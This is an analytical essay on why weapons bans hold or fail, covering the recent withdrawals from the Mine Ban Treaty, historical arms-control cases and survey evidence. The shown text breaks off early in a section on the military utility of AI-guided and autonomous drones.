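More than 53 million mines had been removed or destroyed under the treaty, according to an estimate for 2022. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) counts more than 55 million destroyed from the stockpiles of 94 members alone. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

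Global Rift argues that the stigma also restrained the major powers that stayed out. This is largely true of the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that until 2024 the country had made no new mines, exported none and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. But as with cluster munitions, American forces may simply have had little need for mines in those years. The claim fits Russia poorly, since its forces laid mines in Chechnya soon after the treaty took effect. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began keeping records in 1999.

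Compliance among members has been much better. *Landmine Monitor 2025* identified only one member, Ukraine, whose forces had laid new mines in the period it covered. After mines injured Thai soldiers on the Cambodian border in July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, also a member, of laying new ones. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British-based specialist who examined photographs of them judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

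### Five neighbours of Russia leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also intended to leave. He said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

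The three Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No state had withdrawn from the treaty before. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention.

Finland reversed its position abruptly. In October 2024 it had joined the other Nordic countries in a statement that reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged all other countries to join. All five had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs announced the formal notice of withdrawal in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), and promised that Finland would continue to support the treaty's humanitarian goals.

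Military advice had changed less than government policy, at least in public:

- In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces reviewed the treaty and advised against leaving.
- In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw.
- In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Finnish Defence Forces said they did not see the mines as a critical and necessary capability.

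Finland's armed forces have since changed their position. They want to buy a million mines from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million, with production beginning in 2028. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that one reason for leaving the treaty was information from Ukrainians about how the mines affected the fighting (Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026)). Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland together plan to make millions of mines, and Lithuania has also said it will produce them.

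Estonia's decision to leave the Ottawa Convention had more to do with regional solidarity and deterrence than with any plan to lay mines. According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence, defence minister Hanno Pevkur said after the joint recommendation that the military still saw no need to adopt the weapon and that the region should decide in solidarity. An Estonian minister told LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster, that leaving was "a deterrence message" and an option if needed.

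Finland therefore supports the claim about utility more strongly than Estonia does. Finland came to value the mines more than it had before and is paying for them. Estonia wanted to stand with its neighbours and avoid ruling out a weapon it might one day need. Even a small increase in perceived utility can lead a government to leave a ban if it expects leaving to do it little harm.

Nor could staying in the treaty restrain Russia, which had never joined and was already using mines on a huge scale.

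### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine, a member since the 2000s, was already fighting the kind of war that the other five feared. Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. Ukraine's mine action authorities reported in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres, over a fifth of the country, might be contaminated with mines or other explosives. Global Rift quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry, which said Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

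The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, but a member at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine tried to avoid this rule by telling the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. It argued that it had joined relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

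The argument is sympathetic but legally weak. The treaty bans mines in all circumstances, allows no reservations and expressly deals with withdrawal during a war, so the states that negotiated it plainly foresaw that a member might be attacked. At a meeting in December 2025 that Ukraine did not attend, the other members declared that the treaty could not be suspended.

Ukraine had also used the mines before it announced the suspension. It was still investigating reports that its forces had fired them into the area around occupied Izium in 2022, and signs of wider use increased in 2024 and 2025. The Mine Ban Treaty failed to restrain a member facing a large invasion, a situation that has not arisen under the cluster munitions convention.

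### The change in American policy

The United States banned the export of anti-personnel mines in 1992. In June 2022 President Joe Biden's administration promised not to help anyone use them outside Korea, but in November 2024 it announced that it was sending some to Ukraine. A second shipment followed in December.

Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, suggests that these transfers helped cause the European withdrawals by weakening the norm against mines. The timing fits, since the joint recommendation came four months after the first shipment. But Latvia and Estonia had been debating withdrawal since at least January 2024, so the American decision probably encouraged a movement that had already begun. The decision also complicates the natural experiment, because mines may have seemed more respectable once a powerful democracy supplied them to a victim of aggression.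 If so, perceived horror may have fallen as perceived utility rose.

In December 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would end the geographical limits. According to Abramson, commanders would decide when to use mines designed to deactivate after a set time. The treaty also bans these mines.

### Casualties in 2025

Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which summarises *Landmine Monitor 2026*. This was 10 percent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. About 84 percent of the victims were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. Myanmar had the most casualties (1,891), followed by Syria (1,602), where people were returning home after the fall of Assad's government.

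The withdrawals cannot explain the increase, because no state left the treaty until the last week of 2025. Neither Myanmar nor Syria has ever joined it. The total also includes casualties from unexploded shells and from homemade mines, which armed groups lay regardless of any treaty. Even so, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties recorded in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

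The civilian share of victims has changed little, at 90 percent in 2024 and 84 percent in 2025. These figures provide no evidence that the mines had become less dangerous to civilians by the time the five countries decided to readopt them.

### Whether the mines would help against Russia

*Defence of Baltic States, Poland Runs into Ottawa Treaty on Mines* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM, argued that the Baltic states might need anti-personnel mines because they are too small for their armies to retreat far while waiting for help. PISM considered mines only a last resort for Poland, which had other ways to strike an attacker.

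The Baltic states and Poland are also building defences along their eastern borders. Ditches and anti-tank mines stop vehicles, but enemy engineers on foot can clear a path through them. Anti-personnel mines make that work slower and more dangerous. Leo Kunnas, an Estonian member of parliament, doubted that the border defences would be effective without them, according to Baltic Sentinel's *U.S. Initiative Brings Landmine Issue Back to Focus in Estonia*. In *A quick way to exponentially enhance our defense capability*, his colleague Henn Põlluaas called minefields a cheap and effective barrier for a country with difficult terrain and few soldiers.

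The best recent evidence for their case comes from southern Ukraine, where deep Russian minefields helped stop the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. But those minefields also contained many anti-tank mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty allows, so it is unclear how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

Leonīds Kalniņš, who commanded Latvia's forces in 2024, called anti-personnel landmines a small reinforcing element in a barrier and said they were ineffective against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units. He also said that soldiers would have to watch the minefields day and night, even in peacetime, and that more modern weapons could have the same effect or a greater one. Stohl likewise thinks leaving the treaty is highly unlikely to give the Baltic states and Poland a significant advantage.

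The number of mines a barrier needs depends heavily on its purpose. Postimees' *Anti-personnel landmines in Estonia* gives densities ranging from one or two mines per 100 square metres to one per square metre. A strip 100 metres deep would therefore need 1,000 to 2,000 mines per kilometre at the lower densities and 100,000 at the highest. The million mines Finland plans would be enough for 500 to 1,000 kilometres of thinly laid minefield, but only 10 kilometres at the highest density. Finland's border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long, so the mines could slow an attack along likely routes but could not seal the whole border.

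Critics add that the defender's own people would live with the mines afterwards. Human Rights Watch notes in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that Finnish and Polish authorities still receive requests to clear explosives left from the Second World War. Mikkonen replies that Finland will lay no live mines in peacetime and will know where to find them after a war. This plan is reasonable for minefields that Finland continues to control, but its records will be less useful if shelling moves the mines or the enemy captures the area and lays its own. Newer mines can destroy themselves, but Delval and Rogers warn in *Legality and Reality* (2026) that technical failures make it impossible to eliminate the risk to civilians.

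Kalniņš's doubts are also less persuasive now than when he expressed them. Drones have since made armoured vehicles so vulnerable in Ukraine that Russian troops often attack in small groups on foot, which anti-personnel mines are designed to stop. But drones also help a defender find and kill these soldiers, so they offer an alternative to mines.

Anti-personnel mines would probably help to delay a Russian attack in some places, but nobody has shown that they would decide the outcome. Their military utility is therefore moderate and uncertain. Governments that fear for their country's survival may still refuse to give them up, especially when a mine costs €100 and can be stored for 50 years.

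### Why most members stayed

The treaty still had 162 members in late 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the period in which the five left, and no country outside Russia's neighbourhood had also left. In December 2024, a record 173 states voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty, and only Russia voted against it.

Most of these countries do not expect a neighbour to invade them, so they give up little by accepting a ban. They may have stayed in the treaty because of a strong stigma against the mines, or simply because they have no use for them. Members that do face a serious threat provide better evidence. Norway borders Russia and has stayed, though the border is short and far from its main cities. Lebanon joined despite its repeated wars with Israel, perhaps because mines and cluster munitions had injured so many of its people.

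The treaty's other members responded mildly to the withdrawals. Their final statement in December 2025 expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada, which had led the effort to create the treaty, said it regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them. Governments that still abhorred the mines were evidently reluctant to punish a threatened ally for wanting them back.

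The stigma has had some practical effect even on the five countries that left the treaty. Finland is turning to its own companies partly because most of its usual arms suppliers are in countries that still belong to the treaty and cannot sell it mines, so it will not get its first new Finnish-made mines until at least 2028. By early December 2026, none of the five was known to have laid any mines.

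## How well the claim fits the cases

The five withdrawals from the mine treaty are strong evidence that utility matters, but they concern one weapon and one region. The table below compares sixteen attempts to ban or restrict a weapon. It scores utility and horror as governments judged them when they made the rule, so that the outcome does not influence the scores. A row fits the claim if a ban held on a loathed weapon of low utility. It also fits if states refused to give up a highly useful weapon, broke a ban on it or accepted only a restriction on its use.

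| Weapon and date of rule | Utility at the time | Horror at the time | Form of rule | Outcome | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow, 1139 | High | Probably high | Use ban among Christians | Armies ignored it | Yes |
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Low against one soldier | High | Use ban | Held for rifle fire at soldiers, lapsed elsewhere | Yes |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Thought low | Moderate | Use ban | Collapsed in 1915 | No |
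| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Low, though Britain disagreed | High | Use ban | Held | Yes |
| City bombing, 1907–39 | Unproven, then expected to be high | High | Restriction on use | Collapsed in 1940 | Yes |
| Gas, 1925 | Disputed | High | Use ban | Held between armies that both had gas | Disputed |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1930–36 | High | High | Restriction on use | Collapsed in 1939 | Yes |
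| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in battle | High | Possession ban | Most states complied, the Soviet Union cheated | Disputed |
| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Low | Moderate | Use ban | Held, but no war tested it | Yes |
| Incendiaries, 1980 | High | High | Restriction on use | Mixed | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1980 and 1996 | High | Low, then rising | Restriction on use | Little effect | Yes |
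| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Low for the major powers | High | Possession ban | Held, with violations | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | High | Use ban | Held | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | High | Possession ban | Most members complied, some threatened ones did not | Disputed |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Moderate to high | High | Possession ban | Members complied, makers stayed out | Disputed |
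| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | High | High | Possession ban | No owner joined | Yes |

Eleven rows fit, one does not, and four depend on the coding.

The 1899 ban on gas shells clearly does not fit the claim. Delegates expected gas to be of little military use, so by the claim the ban should have been easy to keep, but it failed in the first war that tested it. The case does fit if the utility of gas is judged as of 1915, when Germany hoped it would break the stalemate. But a government signing a ban cannot know how useful the weapon will look in the next war, so judged this way, the claim can explain why the ban collapsed but could not have been used to predict it.

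The 1925 ban on gas is the most important disputed case. Scharre and Lamberth think that governments had learned by 1939 how little gas could achieve. But Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, cites a prediction in a 1939 British review that chemical troops would be used more in a future war than in the last one. After tests that December, British officers concluded that "we have at our disposal a potential weapon of great value". If Britain did see gas this way, the ban on its use held throughout the largest war in history even though the weapon was valued, which is a serious exception to the claim.

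The other three disputes are as much about whether the bans worked as about how useful the weapons are. The biological weapons ban succeeded if the test is whether most states complied, but not if the test is whether the state with the largest arsenal did. The bans on mines and cluster munitions look successful among their members, but much less so among the countries that make the weapons. The claim also yields no definite prediction for a weapon of moderate utility, so either the success or the failure of a ban can seem to confirm it.

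The claim is right in 11 to 15 of the 16 rows, depending on these judgments. Some of these correct predictions are weak evidence for the claim, because no army wanted weapons with undetectable fragments and the crossbow decree may not have been a weapons ban. The 1993 score for chemical weapons reflects the view of the major powers, but several Arab governments valued gas more highly.

Horror is high, or probably high, in thirteen of the sixteen rows, so it cannot explain much about why some bans held and others failed. Utility explains most of that difference. Horror mainly helps explain why anyone proposed a ban.

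### Comparing similar weapons

Pairs of cases can help where the full table cannot, if the two cases are alike in most other ways.

Comparing gas use in the two world wars cannot show whether lower utility or greater horror explains the restraint in the second. The weapon and several of the armies were the same, but by 1939 gas was less useful, retaliation was faster, the rule against gas was clearer and the horror of it was greater, and each of these changes predicts restraint.

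Gas and nuclear weapons differ more clearly in utility. Scharre and Lamberth compare the two on the assumption that nuclear weapons are at least as abhorrent as gas, but the survey by Dill, Sagan and Valentino put that in doubt. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found that Americans disapproved of nuclear strikes slightly more than chemical ones. The two surveys asked different questions, but neither found a large enough gap in perceived horror to explain why governments banned gas and kept nuclear weapons, so utility remains the better explanation.

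Napalm and cluster munitions fit the claim only until 2008. Napalm attracted far more attention during the Vietnam War, and states restricted it first. But a 2008 treaty bans possession of cluster munitions, while armies may still use napalm against enemy soldiers, so the more notorious weapon now has the weaker rule. Part of the reason is the negotiating procedure, which neither utility nor horror captures. Any member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could block a stricter rule on incendiaries, but no state had a veto over the cluster munitions treaty.

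The best comparison is between anti-personnel mines in 1997 and in 2025, because little changed except their perceived utility. The stigma may have weakened too, but this comparison still isolates the effect of utility much better than the others.

In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth came close to forecasting the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty. They noted that Finland and Ukraine had suggested in 2014 that they might withdraw, and added that other countries might look at Ukraine and doubt whether international goodwill was worth giving up a valuable weapon for defending their borders. They gave no date or probability, but they reasoned from utility before the withdrawals happened, and Finland was among the five countries that left.

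### Scores that depend on the outcome

The appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's paper summarises 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. For each, it lists the rule, whether it was legally binding, how well it worked and why states wanted it, but it has no column for military utility or horror.

The study's main finding is about utility, so that omission means readers cannot use the appendix to check whether attempts to control useful weapons failed more often than attempts to control useless ones. The evidence is in the accompanying histories, where Scharre and Lamberth judged each weapon's value when they already knew how the ban had turned out.

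Judgments about a weapon's utility easily become circular, because a historian may infer low utility from the restraint it is supposed to explain. Watts comes close to this when he suggests that the bans on undetectable fragments and on chemical and biological weapons may reflect the weapons' "relative ineffectiveness" as much as the suffering they cause. He also allows a weapon's regulation-tolerant traits to outweigh its resistant ones, or the reverse, but he assigns no weights to the six traits, so he could account for almost any outcome.

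Using horror to predict bans can also be circular. Bans help create horror, so anyone who measures it today will find that people abhor banned weapons, even if the horror came after the ban.

The claim should be tested only with evidence from before the outcome. The British assessments of gas that Legro found meet this standard, as do statements by Finnish, Latvian and Estonian commanders before their countries left the mine treaty. In a stricter test, coders would see only documents from before each ban and would score utility and horror separately. Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth did not run such a test.

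The appendix's column on motives contains a useful pattern. The counts below include only rules for which Scharre and Lamberth list a single motive.

| Motive | Rules | Wholly or mostly successful | Mixed | Failed or short-lived | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid unnecessary suffering | 12 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| To reduce civilian casualties | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Rules meant to spare soldiers cruel wounds have done much better than rules meant to spare civilians. Treating horror as one quantity hides this difference. Military utility may explain it, since inflicting crueller wounds seldom wins a battle, while attacking cities or merchant ships might win a war. Soldiers also benefit directly when the enemy follows the same rules. But the motive assigned to each rule is a judgment made afterwards. The appendix lists the 1925 ban on gas under unnecessary suffering alone, although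 people in the 1920s also feared gas attacks on cities.

### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

The sixteen rows are a small sample, and they are not independent tests. Gas appears three times and anti-personnel mines twice. The same conference banned both gas shells and expanding bullets. Negotiators also learned from one another, as when the cluster munitions campaign copied the mine campaign.

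The table is also a biased sample of weapons, because governments seldom try to ban something that nobody abhors. This is why horror varies so little across the rows. The table omits the high-explosive shell, for example, which the Hague delegates of 1899 left alone. Adding it and similar weapons would strengthen the case for utility and allow a better test of horror, by comparing equally useful weapons that did and did not provoke a campaign. Rosert's study of napalm and cluster munitions is a rare example of that approach.

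The cases also omit weapons that armies abandoned as ineffective. Without them, it is hard to tell how often a ban restrained anyone rather than formalizing a decision that armies had already made.

### Total bans, small groups and earlier rules

A simpler rule, that total bans hold and restrictions on use fail, ignores both utility and horror. It gets twelve of the sixteen rows right, or thirteen if the mixed record on incendiaries counts as a failure. Both counts treat the disputed bans on biological weapons, mines and cluster munitions as holding. In these cases, whether a ban is total or only restricts use predicts the outcome about as well as utility and horror together.

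The table cannot separate utility from the form of the rule as explanations, because all four restrictions apply to highly useful weapons. Better tests are total bans on very useful weapons and restrictions on weapons of little use. The bans on the crossbow and nuclear weapons are of the first kind, and they restrained nobody who wanted the weapons. The surviving partial rule on exploding bullets is close to the second kind. These cases favour utility as the explanation. Gas in the Second World War may favour the form of the rule, if British officers valued gas as highly as some of their documents suggest.

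Whether a rule counts as total also depends partly on how it is labelled. Scharre and Lamberth's appendix lists the 1907 rule on undefended towns as a ban on use, but their text treats the rules on bombing as restrictions that allowed some attacks and forbade others. They also point out that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions look simple only because the drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. A ban that looks total may therefore owe part of its success to compromises that most people never notice.

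Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to be easier when fewer states have to agree. This helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles and missile defences during the Cold War, and why several of those agreements later collapsed as more powers emerged. It is much less helpful in explaining bans on particular weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, yet more than a hundred have joined the bans on blinding lasers and cluster munitions. Britain and Germany were also the main parties to restraint in the use of gas, submarines and bombers between 1939 and 1945, but the outcome for gas differed from that for the other two.

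Earlier bans on similar weapons seem to help states agree on new ones. The ban on expanding bullets followed the one on exploding bullets, and the Geneva Protocol drew on the failed declaration of 1899. There is less evidence that a precedent makes states comply. The submarine rules of 1930 repeated a procedure that had already failed once, and it failed again. Similar weapons also tend to have similar military utility, so a series of successful bans may owe more to low utility than to precedent.

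The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a different explanation for why states so rarely control arms. They argue that a state must see enough of a rival's forces to be sure the rival is not cheating, but that this much openness can also expose the rival's vulnerabilities. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two keep arming even when both would prefer an agreement. This explains possession bans better than use bans, since soldiers attacked with gas can tell without inspections that the enemy has broken the rules. It fits the Biological Weapons Convention well, since members avoided intrusive inspections and the Soviet Union cheated for almost twenty years.

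### Why gas accidents did not start a gas war

Legro asks why accidents led to escalation in some kinds of warfare and not in others. In the Second World War, accidents and unauthorised attacks involved submarines, bombers and gas, all of which governments considered militarily significant. The bombers that hit London by mistake in August 1940 helped start a bombing campaign, but several incidents involving gas had no such effect:

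- In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed some German soldiers. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the attack as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German forces sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors decided that there was not enough objective evidence and did nothing.
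- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. It was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, and the gas spread through the harbour and over the town. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid and the contamination, along with soldiers. The Allies at first tried to hide what had happened.

Legro attributes this restraint to military culture, an armed force's beliefs about how best to fight. British army officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists. The Royal Air Force did not want gas to displace explosive and incendiary bombs. German commanders relied on fast movement, and gas would have slowed their columns and clogged their supply lines. Each military played down incidents involving a weapon it did not want to use. Britain treated the bombs on London as much more serious because bombing was central to how its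 air force expected to win.

He compared this theory with three others in seven situations, covering Britain and Germany in all three kinds of warfare. Military culture correctly predicted in all seven whether escalation would follow. The conventional view, that military organisations push for escalation once a war begins, was right in only three.

Legro's result is impressive, but it conflicts with the claim less than it seems to. An armed force that thinks a weapon does not suit its way of fighting also thinks the weapon has low military utility. Legro mainly shows that such beliefs can differ from the weapon's actual performance. The Royal Air Force, for example, kept believing in bombing when the campaign was not working as intended. The utility that states perceive can therefore predict restraint, but an outsider cannot infer it from test results alone.

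Fear of retaliation also affected some of these decisions. In 1942 Britain chose to ignore Japan's use of gas in China partly because India was vulnerable to gas attack. Legro replies that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. This supports his view that they did not want a gas war anyway. But he tests his theory on only seven situations, from two countries in one war, which is a narrow base for a general theory.

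### Morrow on compliance in wartime

James Morrow's data cover every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, broken down into pairs of enemies, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. For each subject that the laws of war cover, he scored each side's compliance on a four-level scale from full compliance to none.

Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, ranks eight subjects from the best average compliance to the worst:

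1. chemical and biological weapons
2. ceasefires
3. conduct at sea
4. bombing from the air
5. protection of cultural property
6. treatment of the wounded
7. treatment of prisoners of war
8. treatment of civilians

He attributes the order to how easily individuals can break the rules. A soldier can use gas only if commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Ship captains and pilots fall in between. When individuals can commit violations on their own, the victim cannot tell whether the enemy's government ordered them, so retaliation may punish a government that was trying to comply.

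Commanders' control explains why compliance was worse on prisoners than on bombing and submarine warfare. Utility does not explain this, because killing prisoners usually gains an army little, while bombing and submarine warfare can gain it a great deal. However, the averages for weapons may overstate restraint, because a country without gas, bombers or submarines complies automatically. Morrow's analysis also doesn't measure how useful each violation would have been, so it cannot show whether compliance was best on gas because commanders control its use or because they seldom want to use it.

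His evidence for reciprocity is stronger. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, one side's shift from full compliance to none lowered the other's compliance by about one level on the scale. This was about as large as the difference in compliance between the rules on chemical weapons and those on the treatment of civilians. In the few cases where one side held back despite the other's frequent and serious violations, it had often lacked the means to retaliate. Ukraine's decision not to answer Russian tear gas in kind is therefore unusual.

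Retaliation was far from automatic, though, since the two sides' scores differed more often than they matched. Morrow also found that Britain and Germany used gas in the First World War much more than his model predicts, so the most famous failure of a weapons ban is an exception to his model too. His later book, *Order within anarchy*, reports that violations tend to come early in a war. That fits the idea that states break rules when they expect surprise to give them an advantage, and it matches what happened with gas in 1915 and submarines in 1939.

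Treaties also seem to matter. On the subjects that leave little room for individual violations, both sides complied fully in 59 of 104 cases (57 percent) when both had ratified the treaty, and in 44 of 119 (37 percent) when neither had. Some of this difference may arise because states ratify the rules they already intend to follow. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but that ratification made no such difference for other states. In the 2009 analysis, democracies that had not ratified had the worst record, partly because of their bombing campaigns, which no treaty governed.

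Democracies are the states most exposed to public revulsion, yet they bombed heavily where they had made no formal promise to refrain. This counts against the idea that horror restrains governments by itself. Revulsion may restrain a government only when a treaty sets a definite rule that opponents, allies and voters can hold it to.

Some writers define reciprocity broadly enough to include concern for reputation. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* applies the term to soldiers who treat prisoners well so that others will see them as lawful and civilised. This may describe the soldiers' motives accurately, but reciprocity in this sense overlaps with what other scholars call a taboo, so evidence for one can no longer count against the other.

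### What Americans think of different weapons

In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin tried to separate horror from utility in a survey of 1,046 American adults. Respondents read that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might attack a factory making weapons for enemy warships. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike on a five-point scale and chose one from each pair.

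The researchers randomly varied four features of each strike: the country attacked, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature changes people's answers when the others vary independently.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, in points on the five-point scale |
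|---|---|
| Cyber weapon instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munition instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapon instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological weapon instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

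The small preference for cyber weapons could be due to chance, but the other effects in the table are too large for that. Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties had the strongest influence and that the type of weapon still mattered separately. Respondents agreed when asked directly, with 71.4 percent calling the number of casualties very important and 57.6 percent calling the type of weapon very influential. Their ratings are less clear, because switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". Which feature mattered most therefore depends on the measure and the options the researchers offered.

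Respondents also gave utility less weight when the weapon was abhorrent, whereas the popular claim treats horror and utility as separate factors. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent increased approval by 0.27 points for a conventional strike, 0.15 for a nuclear strike and 0.09 for a biological one. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 percent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 percent chance, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike, although it was seven times as likely to fail.

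The respondents were much less willing to use nuclear weapons than those in the 2013 experiment about al-Qaeda, perhaps because they had several alternatives and because China and Russia could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues doubt that fear of retaliation explains the ranking, since about 87 percent expected a major Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike and nearly the same share expected one after a chemical strike. But they did not ask how severe the counterattack would be, and a nuclear counterattack is much worse than a conventional one.

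The experiment also did not fully separate the weapon from its casualties. Raising the deaths to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. People probably assumed that a nuclear strike would kill many people whatever the description said, so part of their apparent aversion to the weapon itself may have come from not believing the stated number of deaths.

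These results are weak evidence of what governments will do. The respondents came from a paid online panel in one country, they answered questions about an imaginary war, and approving of a single strike is different from accepting a ban. The researchers themselves argue in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* that norms make using a weapon more politically damaging but do not always prevent its use.

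More than two-thirds of the respondents strongly supported bans on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while less than a third strongly supported one on cluster munitions. Largely in line with those answers, the United States has joined the bans on chemical and biological weapons but not the one on cluster munitions. But it has kept its nuclear weapons, which the respondents disliked most and which its government considers the most useful of the four.

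## How much military utility autonomous weapons offer

Most past bans held or failed according to how useful armies thought the weapon was, so the prospects of a ban on autonomous weapons depend heavily on how much more useful they are than the alternatives. With most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target on a screen and locks the drone onto it, and software steers only the final part of the flight, so they are not autonomous weapons.

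A ban limited to autonomous weapons would leave those drones lawful. Militaries would lose only the extra advantage of letting the weapon choose its targets, which most of the published figures do not measure.

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, react faster, need fewer operators per vehicle, and reduce the number of soldiers killed.

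### Jamming and the last kilometre

The pilot of a small attack drone needs a video link to aim it, and jammers near the target often cut that link just before impact. AI guidance software steers the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

The best-known figures on the benefit come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Guidance of this kind raised the success rate from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two findings are consistent, since a 12 percent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 percent rate means about 1.3.

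The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not on a controlled comparison. The drones are also not very precise, according to the study, and Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a particular point on the target. The Kyiv Independent reports a similar rise in one brigade, from 20 to 80 percent, but the figure comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes the guidance systems. The true gain may be smaller, but it is probably real, because Ukraine has been spending scarce money on the technology.

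In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this would mean "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That looks much too high, because if the total stays at about 2 million and AI guidance makes half of them three or four times as likely to hit their targets, hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

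Similar guidance now works at longer ranges. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, argues that since late 2025, Ukrainian drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres have begun to shift the battlefield initiative in Ukraine's favour. They home in on their targets semi-autonomously, which makes them harder to jam. Their range and numbers presumably matter too, so AI guidance explains only part of the shift.

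### Drones that choose for themselves

Weapons that pick their own targets have existed for decades where the target is easy to recognise. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar that transmits. Picking out a soldier or a lorry in a video image is much harder.

Ukraine may have tested fully autonomous drones in combat in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers with no human control. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*). He also said that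 Ukraine had only tested the mode and had never used it more widely (Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026)).

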